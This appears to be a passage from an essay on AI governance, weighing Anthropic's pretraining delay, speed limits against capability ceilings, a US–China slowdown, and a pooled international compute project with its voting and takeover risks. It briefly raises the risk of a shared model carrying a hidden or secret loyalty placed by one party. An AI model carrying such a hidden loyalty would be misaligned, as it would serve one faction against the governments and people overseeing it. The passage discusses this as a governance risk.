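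Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This is a bigger sacrifice than the waiting period. At 14 points a year, six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points, which could easily decide which of two roughly level companies comes first.

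Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. A pause in releases lowers the risk of misuse, but if it lasts much longer than the waiting period for internal use, the company could spend months doing research with a model that nobody else can buy. The waiting period would help prevent dominance only if it came with something like Cotra's rule on selling internal models.

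### Whether slowing down protects the leader

Suppose one company leads another by 3.5 points and both have been gaining 14 a year. The effect of a slowdown on that lead depends almost entirely on its form:

| What happens over the next six months | Lead at the end |
|---|---|
| Both keep their present pace | 3.5 points |
| Both slow to half that pace | 3.5 points |
| Both stop at a limit 2 points above the leader's model | 0 |
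| Only the leader stops | The rival leads by 3.5 points |
| Neither slows, and each speeds up tenfold on reaching the leader's present level | 35 points |

Speed limits keep the leader's capability advantage the same size but make it last longer, because the rival needs more time to catch up. A fixed ceiling on capability closes the gap. A company that pauses alone loses its lead, which is why Anthropic wanted others to stop too. Any slowdown that both companies observe avoids the 35-point gap in the last row.

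Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" for Anthropic. This fairly describes an equal speed limit, at least against competitors bound by it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry, and especially the company he thinks is winning, set the pace. These objections suggest that an agreement should include a ceiling as well as a speed limit, and that somebody other than the leader should set both, but they don't show that slowing is a mistake.

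A government is the obvious choice to enforce limits on AI companies, but it could misuse that power. Ideally, AI Futures Project wants independent assessors to estimate the danger each company creates, with a legal maximum of, for example, a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. If this worked well, it would reward careful companies, but a hostile government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, and their bias would be hard to prove. The American government's treatment of Anthropic in February makes this a realistic worry. Fixed shares of compute are cruder but harder to abuse, because they apply to every company equally.

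If American companies agreed to slow down, competitors outside the agreement would catch up. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the United States' lead in AI. AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. A domestic slowdown could therefore last about a year at most. It might set the United States back by less than that if the companies used the time to protect their secrets, because a lead is worth little if China can steal the technology behind it.

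Amodei would seek an agreement with China while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. The controls would protect American companies from losing their lead during a slowdown. But China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage in compute, so promises about safety would do little to ease the fear of domination behind the fifth premise. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could stop a misunderstanding from growing into a crisis.

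### An international project

A more ambitious proposal is for governments to pool most frontier compute in one international project instead of leaving it with companies. They would share the resulting models, which companies could still use to build products, and forbid anyone else to train beyond an agreed limit. The second premise would no longer hold, because no company would have enough chips to get far ahead of the others. The fifth premise would be weaker, because a member government could rely partly on its own vote and inspectors instead of a foreign company's promise.

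The project would itself concentrate enormous power. Its director would run the world's best AI with no close competitor, so one hidden loyalty or one badly trained model could affect every member. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any central project against a coup.

Whether the project would be safer than a dominant company depends on who could take it over. If all its data centres were in the United States, the American government could quickly seize them, whatever the treaty said. If instead three members hosted 40%, 30% and 30% of the chips, and each had its own copy of the weights, a member that seized its own site would leave the other two with at least 60% of the compute and equally good AI. Those two would have to cooperate to counter it, but they would have a strong reason to do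 so.

Voting rules involve a similar trade-off. With ten equal members and a two-thirds majority, seven governments could use the AI against the other three. Requiring unanimity for every decision would prevent this, but it would also let one government block an urgent repair. The project could require unanimity for any military use and let a small technical committee order an immediate shutdown. A hostile member could still abuse the shutdown power, though this would do far less harm than abusing the AI.

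Members of a joint project would have to look for hidden data centres and check that nobody had put a secret loyalty into a shared model. A government that refused to join might attack the project for the same reasons it would attack a dominant company. Inviting every major power would reduce that danger but give more governments access to dangerous capabilities.

States could get some of the same protection by keeping their own chips and agreeing on limits. AI Futures Project thinks such an agreement could provide years, potentially decades, of extra time, whereas a domestic slowdown would provide about one year. The agreement would need stronger verification than company auditors can provide, such as devices that monitor the network traffic between chips. It would also create a new danger, because a government that withdrew could put all its unused computing power into AI research at once.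 Separate national fleets would prevent a single director from controlling everything, but each government would know that the others still had the means to start racing again.
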